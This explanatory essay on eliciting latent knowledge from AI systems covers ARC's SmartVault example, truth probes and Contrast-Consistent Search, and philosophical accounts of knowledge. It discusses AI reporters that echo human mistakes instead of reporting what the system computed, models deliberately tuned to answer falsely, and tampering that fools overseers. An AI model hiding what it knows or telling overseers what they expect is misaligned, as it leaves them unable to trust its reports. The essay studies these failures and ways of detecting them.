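# Knowledge versus belief in eliciting latent knowledge from language models

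## What is latent knowledge, and how is it looked for?

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the open problem in AI safety of getting an AI system to report facts that its computation reflects but that its answers may hide or leave out. The knowledge is "latent" because nobody can read it off the system's ordinary output. The problem is hardest when a system has worked out more than the people questioning it, since they then can't check its answers themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the problem in detail, and later work often starts from its example.

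### The SmartVault

The example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI runs it. The AI is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the video so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next if the AI took those actions. People mark predicted videos good or bad, another model learns to copy their marks, and the AI searches for an action sequence whose predicted video would get a good mark.

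The search picks action sequences by how good the resulting video looks. Some sequences that look good keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond on its pedestal while a robber takes the real one. None of this requires malice. In Astral Codex Ten's blog essay on the report, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The owner sees the same picture whether or not the diamond is there, and approves. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors don't want to depend on them, partly because a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat those too, and partly because they think it would be bad to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

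If the thief is going to tape a photograph over the lens, the camera will go on showing a diamond after the diamond has gone. But a predictor that reliably forecasts such video must somewhere have taken the photograph into account. Christiano and colleagues write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering (the quotation marks are theirs), so the plan is to ask it.

People question the predictor through a reporter, an attached component that shares the part of the predictor's computation that works out what is going on. They train the reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training needs correct answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. For example, they could train the reporter on cases where a weak AI runs the vault and anybody can spot its attempts at tampering. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in easy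 cases will continue to do so when people can no longer follow events.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in coarser categories, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points the diamond occupies and answers with the category they fall under. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would conclude. If a photograph covers the lens and the reporters are asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

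People answer the training cases correctly, so what a person would conclude matches what is true. The human simulator and the direct translator therefore give the same answers, and nothing in the data favours the direct translator. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues consider many fixes and find a flaw in each, at least in the worst case, which is the case they care about. One fix is to have a clever person operate the vault, fool the people watching, and label the results from her inside knowledge. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer thorough enough to check for every trick a human operator could have invented. Such a reporter still gives wrong answers about tricks beyond any human. Another fix is to favour simple reporters during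 training, on the theory that translating a finished conclusion takes less work than simulating a person's reasoning. That is plausible if translation is easy, but if the predictor tracks the world atom by atom, picking "the diamond" out of its computation might take more machinery than imitating a person. *ARC's first technical report*, in which ARC published the work, places the core difficulty here, in learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

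*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct. The paper calls an answer honest if it is the one to which the system itself assigns the highest probability. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside the training set, a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict can do exactly as well in training as an honest one. The theorem shows that training may produce such a system, but doesn't estimate how often. It also assumes that training doesn't favour either of two systems that perform equally well, though real training may. The theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, and researchers can also look inside the system.

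### Reading a model's internal states

Much of the experimental work uses language models, which are programs trained to predict text. A language model breaks its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. An internal state here means a pattern in the activations that may represent whether a statement is true. If such patterns exist, they form during training without anyone deciding where, so researchers have to find them.

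One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads an answer from the activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow what is now a common recipe. They feed the model simple statements, some true ("The city of Paris is in France.") and some false, and record the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtract the average, so that each statement becomes a list of numbers *h* centred on zero. Then they fit a list of weights *w*, one per number, so that

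p(true) = σ(*w* · *h*)

comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Here *w* · *h* is a weighted sum, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The list *w* picks out a direction in the space of activations, which people in the field call a truth direction. The test is whether the probe sorts statements it was not fitted to. Azaria and Mitchell had done much the same in 2023 with a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, according to *Truth is Universal* (2024).

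Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simple probe, the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones. In the larger of their models, probes fitted only to comparisons between numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. The two kinds of statement share neither subject nor wording, so the probe had presumably found something fairly general. But a probe learns whatever separates the two sets of statements it is given, which may not be truth. Marks and Tegmark discuss another possibility, which they call "close association". In plain statements that place cities in countries, the closely associated pairs, such as Beijing and China, are also the true ones.

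Probes of this kind need somebody who knows the answers to label the training statements, a limitation the SmartVault example makes obvious. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way around this called Contrast-Consistent Search. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be.

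The method starts from a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions. Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtract that average from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions, because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the word itself. Then they search for a direction that assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and that makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

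(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything meets this condition without distinguishing true from false. The right-hand term penalizes such a probe because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01. The search uses no labels, but it does not settle which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, though they also sketch a way to settle it without labels.

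Across ten sets of questions and five models, the search was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. (A sixth model was left out of the average because it had trained on most of the questions.) A probe trained with labels got 83.7%, so the activations held plenty of information about the right answers, and the unlabelled search recovered about a quarter of the labelled probe's gain over the models' own answers. In a test more relevant to elicitation, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This substantially affected only one model. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the search's accuracy held steady. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, according to a footnote, so the prefix may have disrupted the model's answers without misleading it. According to *Cluster-norm for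 Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), features other than truth can also pass the consistency test, so the search may find something other than the knowledge being sought.

A cleaner test needs a model that gives false answers by design. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In addition problems, the Bob version accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained probes on Alice prompts alone and then applied them to Bob prompts. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means it always ranks the false statement higher. The best method recovered 89% of the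 gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when they trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. That is about as close as the early experiments got to a working SmartVault reporter, but the same tuning had taught these models to give the right answers under Alice's name, so they were bound to represent those answers internally.

Researchers have since developed more methods, such as training a separate decoder to answer questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside the model that can access the model's internal states and report on them.

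### Believing and knowing

All of these methods recover something that tends to match the truth, but it is less clear whether this counts as knowledge. To address that question, we can start with the everyday difference between believing and knowing.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who must decide whether a player was offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. One day a linesman makes a mistake, and the referee trusts him and calls offside. The referee honestly says what he believes, but he doesn't know that the player was offside, because it is false. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes, so he discounts what they tell him and disallows a good goal. If we changed their story so that he still ignored the linesmen but made a call on a hunch and happened to be right, he would have a true belief, but most people would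 still hesitate to say that he knew.

Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on statements containing "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was close to 0 between the fourth and tenth layers, meaning they systematically marked true statements false and false ones true. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers mostly reflect surface features of the sentence, including whether it contains a "not", and that the model has not yet computed truth in general at that depth. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handles both sorts of sentence, so the failure does not describe the model as a whole. It is still unclear whether the early state, which separates true from false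 for nearly every plain statement of this form, amounts to knowing where Paris is.

Writers on the subject mostly pass over the difference between knowledge and belief. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short project statement, refers to the "beliefs" of models and what systems "know" in the same sentence. Burns and colleagues put both words in quotation marks. Friedl and colleagues note in a footnote that no theory of knowledge is universally accepted, and define the goal as a system that honestly reports its beliefs. Mallen and colleagues instead define it as finding patterns that robustly track the true state of the world. The two goals differ whenever a system is mistaken, because an honest report of a false belief does not track the true state of the world.

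Experimenters have also begun to study the internal states behind correct answers. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) compares the correctness of models' answers with the stability of the underlying activations as the form of the question changes. Putting questions in other languages sharply lowered accuracy in several families of models and also shifted the activations. A model can evidently have the right answer and a matching internal state when a question is asked one way, but answer wrongly from a different internal state when it is asked another way. This raises the question of whether having a correct internal state about a fact is enough for a model to know it.

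## What did the report that posed the problem mean by "knows"?

Christiano and colleagues write that the definition of "knowledge" is the main part of their problem statement, but that they don't have a formal one. Instead, they list seven informal criteria in an appendix. Two of these are close to conditions that philosophers put on knowledge, though neither is an exact match.

### What counts as a solution

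*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* starts from whatever system a developer would have built anyway. In the SmartVault example, that system is the predictor, whose loss measures the error in its video forecasts. To solve ELK, a developer must change the system and its training, using a similar amount of computation, so that it can also answer questions in ordinary language. The new system must run about as fast as the old one and do its original job about as well when nobody asks it anything. Most importantly, when asked a question, it must not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

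ARC's condition is weaker than a requirement to tell the truth. Suppose a photograph covers the camera lens during a break-in, but the predictor computes that the lens is clear. A reporter that says the camera is working gives a false answer but meets the condition, because the system had not worked out anything better. Now suppose the lens is clear, but the predictor computes that it is covered, and the reporter says that it is clear. The reporter has misreported what the predictor believes, which Friedl and colleagues would call dishonest. It still meets ARC's condition, because the answer is true and nobody can know that a true answer is the worse one. Since the condition concerns knowledge, a system can meet it while hiding a false belief.

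### The seven criteria

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a situation where that training would produce a bad reporter. To win, the breaker must show that the reporter gave answer A although the system knew that A′ was better. The criteria are a checklist for showing this.

Take the thief who tapes a photograph over the lens. The owner asks, "Is the camera showing what is really in the room?" and the reporter says yes. Here A is "yes", A′ is "no", and the fact in question, which Christiano and colleagues call Z, is whether something covers the lens. The case fits the criteria like this:

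1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, and it has the same plain meaning in the training examples. The owner means what she meant when a weak AI knocked the camera sideways and everyone could see it.
2. The two answers are very different. "Yes" and "no" obviously are. If she had asked how far the diamond had moved, the gap between the answers would have to be large compared with the uncertainty about the distance.
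3. Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them. The owner knows what a covered lens does to a picture, even if she could never follow how the thief reached it.
4. The AI understands everything relevant about how people use the words. It can predict what they would say about covered cameras, including hypothetical ones, and it would answer correctly where people could work out the truth themselves, if correct answers lowered its loss.
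5. Z matters to the loss. With the diamond gone, the best forecast is a diamond if the photograph is up and an empty pedestal if it isn't, and the wrong choice costs a lot.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and that correlation causes the lower loss. For instance, some group of numbers inside the predictor might take one value when something blocks the lens and another when nothing does, and the predictor might forecast better because of it.
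7. On this particular input, the system's outputs have a much lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than they would in some counterfactual situation where A is right, and the same feature is the reason. The forecast shows a diamond. It is accurate as things stand, and it would have been badly wrong if the thief had taken the diamond and left the lens alone.

Under the criteria about the question, the answers and the AI's grasp of language, the builder can't excuse a bad answer as a misunderstanding. The report's last two criteria are more like a theory of knowledge.

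Robust correlation is a form of reliability, since a feature that tracks the lens across many situations usually indicates its state correctly. Christiano and colleagues don't say how strong the correlation must be, or over which situations to measure it. They also require the feature to affect the forecast, which reliability alone would not. A pattern in the activations that matched the state of the lens perfectly but had no effect on the forecast would not count as knowledge.

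We need the test on the particular input because a feature can be right in general but irrelevant in the case at hand. The test looks a lot like sensitivity, the condition that the state would not indicate the statement if the statement were false, but it holds the outputs fixed. We score the forecast that the predictor actually made against a different world, without considering what the predictor would have forecast in that world.

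If "robustly" allows for one blind spot, a state can meet all seven criteria without being sensitive to the fact. Suppose the feature tracks covered lenses nearly everywhere but, through some accident of training, also switches on whenever the vault door is open at night. Tonight the door is open and a photograph covers the lens, so the feature is on and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. The same forecast would do badly on a night when the diamond was gone and the lens was clear, so the case passes. But if the thief had left the lens clear tonight, the door would still have been open, the feature would still have been on, and the predictor would have made the same forecast.

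Holding the outputs fixed makes some sense. Leaving randomness aside, a trained network's activations depend only on its weights and its input, so if those stay the same, the activations do too, whatever happens in the world. To ask whether they would have been different, we must decide how the input would have been different, and Christiano and colleagues avoid that step.

The report's definition still needs a counterfactual, and the report specifies only "some kind of" one. The choice matters even in its own example. Suppose the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and the reporter wrongly says yes. That answer would have been right if nobody had broken in, or if the diamond were sitting behind the photograph. In either case, the camera would have shown a diamond and the forecast would have done just as well. With a good enough photograph, it is hard to find a natural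 counterfactual in which the forecast does worse, so on a plain reading the case fails the last criterion. The question about the lens passes if we hold the theft fixed. Most people would say that the predictor knows about both the diamond and the lens.

### Leaving the verdict to people

This is less damaging than it sounds, because Christiano and colleagues do not offer the criteria as necessary conditions for knowledge. They say they don't know how to define the criteria precisely or test them in an arbitrary situation. They claim only that an example that unambiguously meets all seven is compelling evidence against a proposed method. A breaker might still produce an example that meets every criterion but in which the AI, intuitively, didn't know, and the builder would then argue that point. They ultimately rely on human judgment, which they call unsatisfying, and they don't expect a formal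 definition until somebody has solved the problem.

Their defence is that the hard cases don't matter yet, because every method they consider fails in some situation where nobody doubts that the AI knows better. They think the field will have made significant progress by the time it is debatable whether the AI really knew.

The report also limits the problem to questions that already make sense to people and would have a clear answer for someone who understood what was happening. One borderline case is an AI that explains flu by viruses while its overseers explain it by miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill at a party, the report's intuitive answer is that the AI should say miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people call by that name. If a poisoner went through the guest list, the AI should say that miasma was not to blame. But the report would not count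 a wrong answer about miasma against a method, because people's idea of miasma is too vague to support clear statements.

Deferring the hard cases works well for the game because the breaker needs only one clear failure, and the criteria help people recognize one. But someone who trains a probe on a language model usually wants to claim that the model knew something and the probe recovered it. The criteria help much less with that, and they leave many cases in today's experiments unsettled.

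Mallen and colleagues' models are a good example, because probes could often read the correct sum even when the name "Bob" made the model accept a wrong one. The early criteria are easy to meet here, since the question is clear and the answers differ. But under Bob's name the model lowers its loss by accepting the wrong sum, and to count as knowledge, the feature that carries the correct answer has to help it do that. The feature may help, since one way to find the sum Bob would accept is to work out the true one and raise its first digit. Or it may be left over from training under Alice's name and have no effect on what the model says for Bob. We can't tell which from a probe's accuracy. The counterfactual is no easier to apply, because there is no situation in which 12 + 25 equals 47, and changing the numbers would change the input.

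Ordinary facts raise a different difficulty. Language models first learn by predicting text, so their loss depends directly on what people write about Paris and only indirectly on where Paris is. When people mostly write something false, a feature that tracks what they write would give a lower loss than one that tracks the truth. The predictor in the SmartVault doesn't have this problem because its loss depends on what a camera records.

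So the debatable cases came up early, while elicitation methods were weak. Christiano and colleagues can still ignore these cases when they reject a training method, but people who want to say what a probe has found in a real model cannot ignore them.

### Why information is not enough

An accurate probe does show that the activations carry information about the right answer. Some months before ARC published its report, Flint (2021) considered whether carrying information amounts to knowledge, in a series of Alignment Forum posts called *The accumulation of knowledge*. Flint asked what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. Flint wanted to be able to tell whether an AI understands something, as a defence against AIs that deceive people. This practical motive was close to ARC's.

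The simplest idea is that a region holds knowledge if it resembles its surroundings, as a map resembles a coast. It fails at once for a computer, which can store a map as ones and zeros that look nothing like the coast. A better idea uses mutual information, which for a region R and its environment E is

I(R; E) = H(R) + H(E) − H(R, E)

Here H, the entropy, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine how something is arranged. If examining the region saves us five questions about the environment, the region and the environment share five bits. The measure applies to a range of possible arrangements, not a single one, so we have to imagine running the same set-up many times.

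Flint imagines a computer in a shipping container, with a camera and a program that finds a certain object and records its position. Over many runs with the object in different places, the computer's memory comes to share information with the object's position, however the computer encodes it. This counts as knowledge under the definition, as it should. But light that bounces off the object also strikes everything else in the container, including the metal case around the computer. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and over time these marks come to share a lot of information with the object's position. By this definition, the case also knows where the object is. Flint adds that anything shares perfect information with itself, so the definition would count a rock as a perfect map of itself and imply that a computer learns nothing by using a microscope to draw its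 own circuits.

Readers of the post objected to the example of the metal case. One pointed out that the marks on the metal carry information only if we measure them extremely finely, whereas a much cruder measurement is enough to read the computer's record. Another argued that the marks tell us little about the object if we are unsure what else has struck the metal. Both objections are fair, and the one about precision suggests why Christiano and colleagues wanted a correlation to be robust, but neither helps with the example of the rock.

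Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but must also be useful and accessible, so that something can use it to steer towards a goal. Somebody proposed keeping the simple definition and calling information accessible, relative to a goal, when it helps an object reach that goal. Flint answered that we would then need to say what a goal is. In ARC's criteria, the loss stands in for a goal. The marks on the computer's case would fail these criteria because the marks don't help the computer do anything. A probe can make the same mistake as the simple definition by finding information in the activations that the model never uses.

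However, tying knowledge to use seems to exclude some things that a predictor could know and an owner would want to hear. The SmartVault's predictor might work out that the thief passed the diamond to an accomplice in the corridor, out of the camera's sight. If this makes no difference to the video, the forecast is equally good whether or not it happened, so the case fails the test on the particular input. Flint also rejects the idea that knowledge is just whatever brings about action, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), and the series ends without a definition that avoids its counterexamples.

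### Right for the normal reason

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Paul Christiano proposed a way to do without a definition of "knows". The 2021 report already contained an early form of the idea. Christiano and colleagues imagined a man called Bob who says that the capital of France is Paris. If a tiny machine in his brain had computed the answer and made him say it, they wrote, it would be plainly wrong to explain his correct answer by saying he had learned it in school.

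Christiano applies the same idea to the predictor. He would collect many situations where the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. In each of them the model predicts a very specific pattern: millions of pixels that form a diamond, consistent across cameras and steady over time. He would then look for a mechanistic explanation of this pattern, in terms of the model's weights and inputs. The explanation might be that light bounces off an arrangement of atoms that stays put. When the model predicts the same pattern in a new situation, he would check whether that explanation still accounts for it.

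If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation for an unchanged picture fails. Christiano thinks it fails even if the copy is perfect to the last atom. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances don't dislodge them, but here the robber caused a huge disturbance and carefully arranged for it to leave no trace. Christiano suggests that if the robber did something that left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could reasonably say the robber hadn't stolen it.

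Nobody has to say what the model knows. In practice there would be many reasons why a diamond looks safe, and some tampering might slip into the trusted examples. Suppose the separate reasons occur with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Christiano picks a small number ε, larger than the total probability of the bad reasons, and calls a set of reasons S plausibly good if

Σ p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ p_k over all reasons

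A new case is suspect if at least one plausibly good set fails to account for it. This causes some false alarms, because an honest reason rarer than ε looks the same as tampering.

Christiano considers another kind of false alarm more serious. If nobody ever tried to rob the vault in the trusted examples, then a clever new defence that stops a robber is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to be safe. He tentatively suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A quiet night and a clever defence both affect the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a thief who fools both sensors affects them in some other way. The method would therefore look for the earliest point where the two sensors' causal histories meet. He says only that this looks plausible for simple kinds of explanation.

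Some of his examples concern language models. A character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because it thinks the character wouldn't know. Someone may give the same answer to two forms of a question because the model recognized that they were the same, or by coincidence. These descriptions still use "know" and "think", but a detector would only need to tell the two mechanisms apart in each case.

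This brings the problem closer to what people usually mean by knowledge, since an answer that is right by coincidence would count as abnormal. But the normal reason for an answer can still be a poor one. Suppose a model sorts true from false statements about cities by how often the two names in each statement occur together, as in Marks and Tegmark's worry about close association, and does so in every trusted example. Association is then the normal reason, and a detector would not flag the model for relying on it again. The approach also needs a definition of "explanation", and Christiano said in 2022 that ARC did not yet have one. He recommended that experimenters work on detecting anomalies, where he thought the models of the time posed hard problems, though he did not think they posed hard instances of ELK.

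Some researchers tried his suggestion, with mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, detectors did very well on many but not all tasks, and no mechanistic method consistently beat simpler ones that used only activations. Detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* also separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks.

ARC has since given this idea lower priority. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher writing for himself lists five ingredients of the current plan and marks anomaly detection as optional. He says that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on why models get a low loss at all. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now back as ARC's executive director, says he still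 believes that explanations will help to define what to train for in terms of the causes behind what people observe. But ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because finding any explanation of a large network's behaviour looks like the main obstacle. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC's current plan is to predict from a model's weights how it will behave in new situations, and none of the five ingredients is an account of what it takes for a model to know something.

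## What can knowledge require beyond true belief?

ARC can leave open what it takes to know something, but philosophers have argued about it since Plato, usually with people in mind. Nearly all agree that nobody can know a falsehood. Most also agree that a person can't know something she doesn't believe, though Colin Radford disputed this in 1966 with the case of an examinee who keeps giving right answers while thinking he is guessing. Since a true belief can rest on a hunch, most accounts of knowledge require something more than true belief, but philosophers disagree about what.

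### Gettier's ten coins

For a long time the usual answer was justification, meaning good grounds. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, wrote it out as a definition and pointed to close relatives in the work of Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer:

A person S knows a statement p exactly when p is true, S believes it, and S has justification for that belief.

In "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?", Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that if she correctly deduces a conclusion from a belief she is justified in holding, she is justified in believing the conclusion too.

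Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of both facts. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good grounds for it. He still doesn't know it, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket rather than the ones in his own that make it true.

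An obvious repair is to rule out any belief reached through a false step. This excludes Smith's belief, because he reasoned from the false claim "Jones will get the job". But in some problem cases the person does no reasoning, so the rule doesn't exclude them.

### Fake barns

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son. He clearly sees a real barn and calls it a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché fakes that look exactly like barns from the road. He hasn't come across any yet, but if a fake had stood in that spot, he would have called it a barn. Goldman expects most of us to say at first that Henry knows it is a barn, and to take that back when we hear about the fakes.

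Henry has the same evidence with or without the fakes, so his justification can't explain the difference. Goldman's explanation is that knowing something involves telling it apart from the alternatives. As a first attempt he adds this condition to true belief:

There is no relevant alternative q, incompatible with p, such that if q were true, S would still believe that p.

Henry doesn't know that he is seeing a barn, because a fake barn is a relevant alternative in that district. Sam correctly recognizes Judy in the street, but he doesn't know that it is Judy if he would also have said "Judy" on meeting her twin sister Trudy.

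Goldman then raises an objection to his own formula. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes it is a dog. Wolves often visit the field, and Oscar tends to mistake wolves for dogs, so the formula wrongly implies that he doesn't know the dachshund is a dog. Goldman replies that an alternative should count only if it would produce the same belief by looking the same, at least in the respects that led to the belief. A wolf doesn't count because it looks nothing like a dachshund, whereas a fake barn looks just like the barn in front of Henry.

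Deciding which alternatives are relevant is much harder. If every logical possibility counted, we would know almost nothing about the world, because Descartes's evil demon could fake any appearance. Goldman asks whether it would affect Henry's knowledge if the only fake barns were in Sweden, or if Sweden had once had a single fake barn and now had none. Henry's circumstances may settle which alternatives are relevant, or the word "know" may leave this partly to the speaker, so that a student who has just come out of a class on Descartes takes seriously possibilities she would normally ignore. Goldman leans toward the second view but remains officially neutral.

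He also notes that we are tempted to say an electric-eye door "knows" somebody is coming, though it would be odd to say the door has good reasons for thinking so. He takes this as a sign that the everyday idea of knowledge grew out of telling things apart, as animals do with predators and prey, and that philosophers had made the idea too intellectual.

### Reliable processes

Three years later he gave justification itself a similar treatment. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, compares the ways of forming beliefs that we distrust, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, with those that we trust, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning. The distrusted ones often lead to error, and the trusted ones mostly lead to truth. So he proposes that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If a process yields T true beliefs and F false ones,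 then

reliability = T / (T + F)

He doesn't say how high this must be, except that it can be lower than 1, and he leaves it vague whether to count only actual cases or realistic possible ones as well. Even perfect reasoning will often produce false beliefs if it starts from false beliefs. For reasoning and memory he therefore requires only conditional reliability, which is the share of resulting beliefs that are true when the input beliefs are true. He also requires the input beliefs to be justified.

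The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the simplest reliabilist account of knowledge, on which S knows that p if p is true, S believes it, and a reliable process formed the belief. This account wrongly counts Smith's belief as knowledge, since he relied on a company president's word, a count of coins, and a valid deduction, all of which are dependable. Goldman recognized that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge for other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, his 1986 account of knowledge requires a process to be reliable both over its many uses and in situations similar to the actual one.

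The best-known difficulty for Goldman's account of justification is a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable there, but it doesn't seem to justify anything. Goldman offers three ways out and isn't sure which is best. We could accept that wishful thinking does justify beliefs in such a world, count only environments that nobody manipulates, or judge each process by how reliable it is in our world. In the version he develops, we list the processes we take to be reliable here and apply that list everywhere. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) counts clairvoyance among the theory's three main problems. Goldman's version might also deal with that problem, since clairvoyance isn't on the list. But it makes justification depend on what we already believe about our faculties, and we could be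 mistaken. Whether a belief is justified also depends on how broadly we describe the process that produced it, which is known as the generality problem.

### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick asked how a particular belief would have varied with the fact it is about. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), an abridged part of his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, he adds two conditions to truth and belief. They now usually go by the names sensitivity and adherence:

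Sensitivity: if p were not true, S would not believe that p.

Adherence: if p were true, S would believe that p.

In symbols, these are ¬p □→ ¬B(p) and p □→ B(p), where ¬ means "not", B(p) means that S believes that p, and the boxed arrow means "if the one were so, the other would be so". Philosophers often explain such statements with possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have gone. To check sensitivity, we look only at the worlds that are most like ours except that p is false. Adherence requires S to believe p both in the actual world, where p is true, and in the nearby worlds where p is true and other things are slightly different.

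Smith's belief about the coins isn't sensitive. If he had put nine coins in his pocket that morning, the man who will get the job would not have had ten, but Smith would still have believed that the man had ten. Henry's belief isn't sensitive either if there are fake barns all over the district, because one of them might have stood where the real barn stands. If the fakes are all in another country, the field would have been empty without the barn, and Henry would not have believed there was one. Nozick can therefore say that the relevant alternatives are those that would or might have been the case if p had been false.

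Adherence is needed for a stranger case. Psychologists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank, and one of the beliefs they give him is that he is floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain. This belief is true, and it's sensitive, since he wouldn't hold it if he were outside the tank. But the psychologists could just as well have made him believe that he was on a beach, so it isn't the case that if he were in the tank, he would believe that he was. Nozick also applies adherence to an example of Gilbert Harman's, in which newspapers report a dictator's death and then all the media falsely deny it. Everyone who hears the denial believes it or doesn't know what to think, but one man happens to miss it and goes on believing the truth. Nozick is reluctant to say that this man knows, because he would have believed the denial if he had heard it.

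In the full book, Nozick also takes into account the method by which someone forms a belief. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her feelings, so she would have believed it anyway. But surely she knows he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore holds the method fixed and asks what she would believe if he were ill and she looked at him. Most later accounts do something similar, and their verdicts depend heavily on how they describe the method.

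### What follows from what we know

Suppose you are awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem. It follows that you are not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri with psychologists feeding you the experience of sitting in Jerusalem. Nozick thinks that you know you are sitting there but not that you aren't in the tank. If you weren't on the chair, you would be standing up or asleep nearby, and you wouldn't believe that you were sitting. But if you were in the tank, you would still believe that you weren't.

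This conflicts with the principle that knowledge is closed under known entailment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* states one version:

Anyone who knows p, and comes to believe q because she knows that it follows from p, also knows q.

Nozick rejects the principle and sees this as an advantage. A sceptic argues that since we can't know that we aren't in the tank, we can't know anything incompatible with being in it. Nozick grants that we don't know we are outside the tank, but holds that we can still know those other things. However, the same reasoning implies that someone can know "p and q" without knowing q, which Wolff, in *Philosophical Explanations*, says many people regard as reducing the approach to absurdity. If you believe that you are on a chair in Jerusalem and not in a tank, the nearest way for the whole statement to be false is for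 you to have stood up. You would notice that, so you can know the whole statement without knowing that you are not in a tank.

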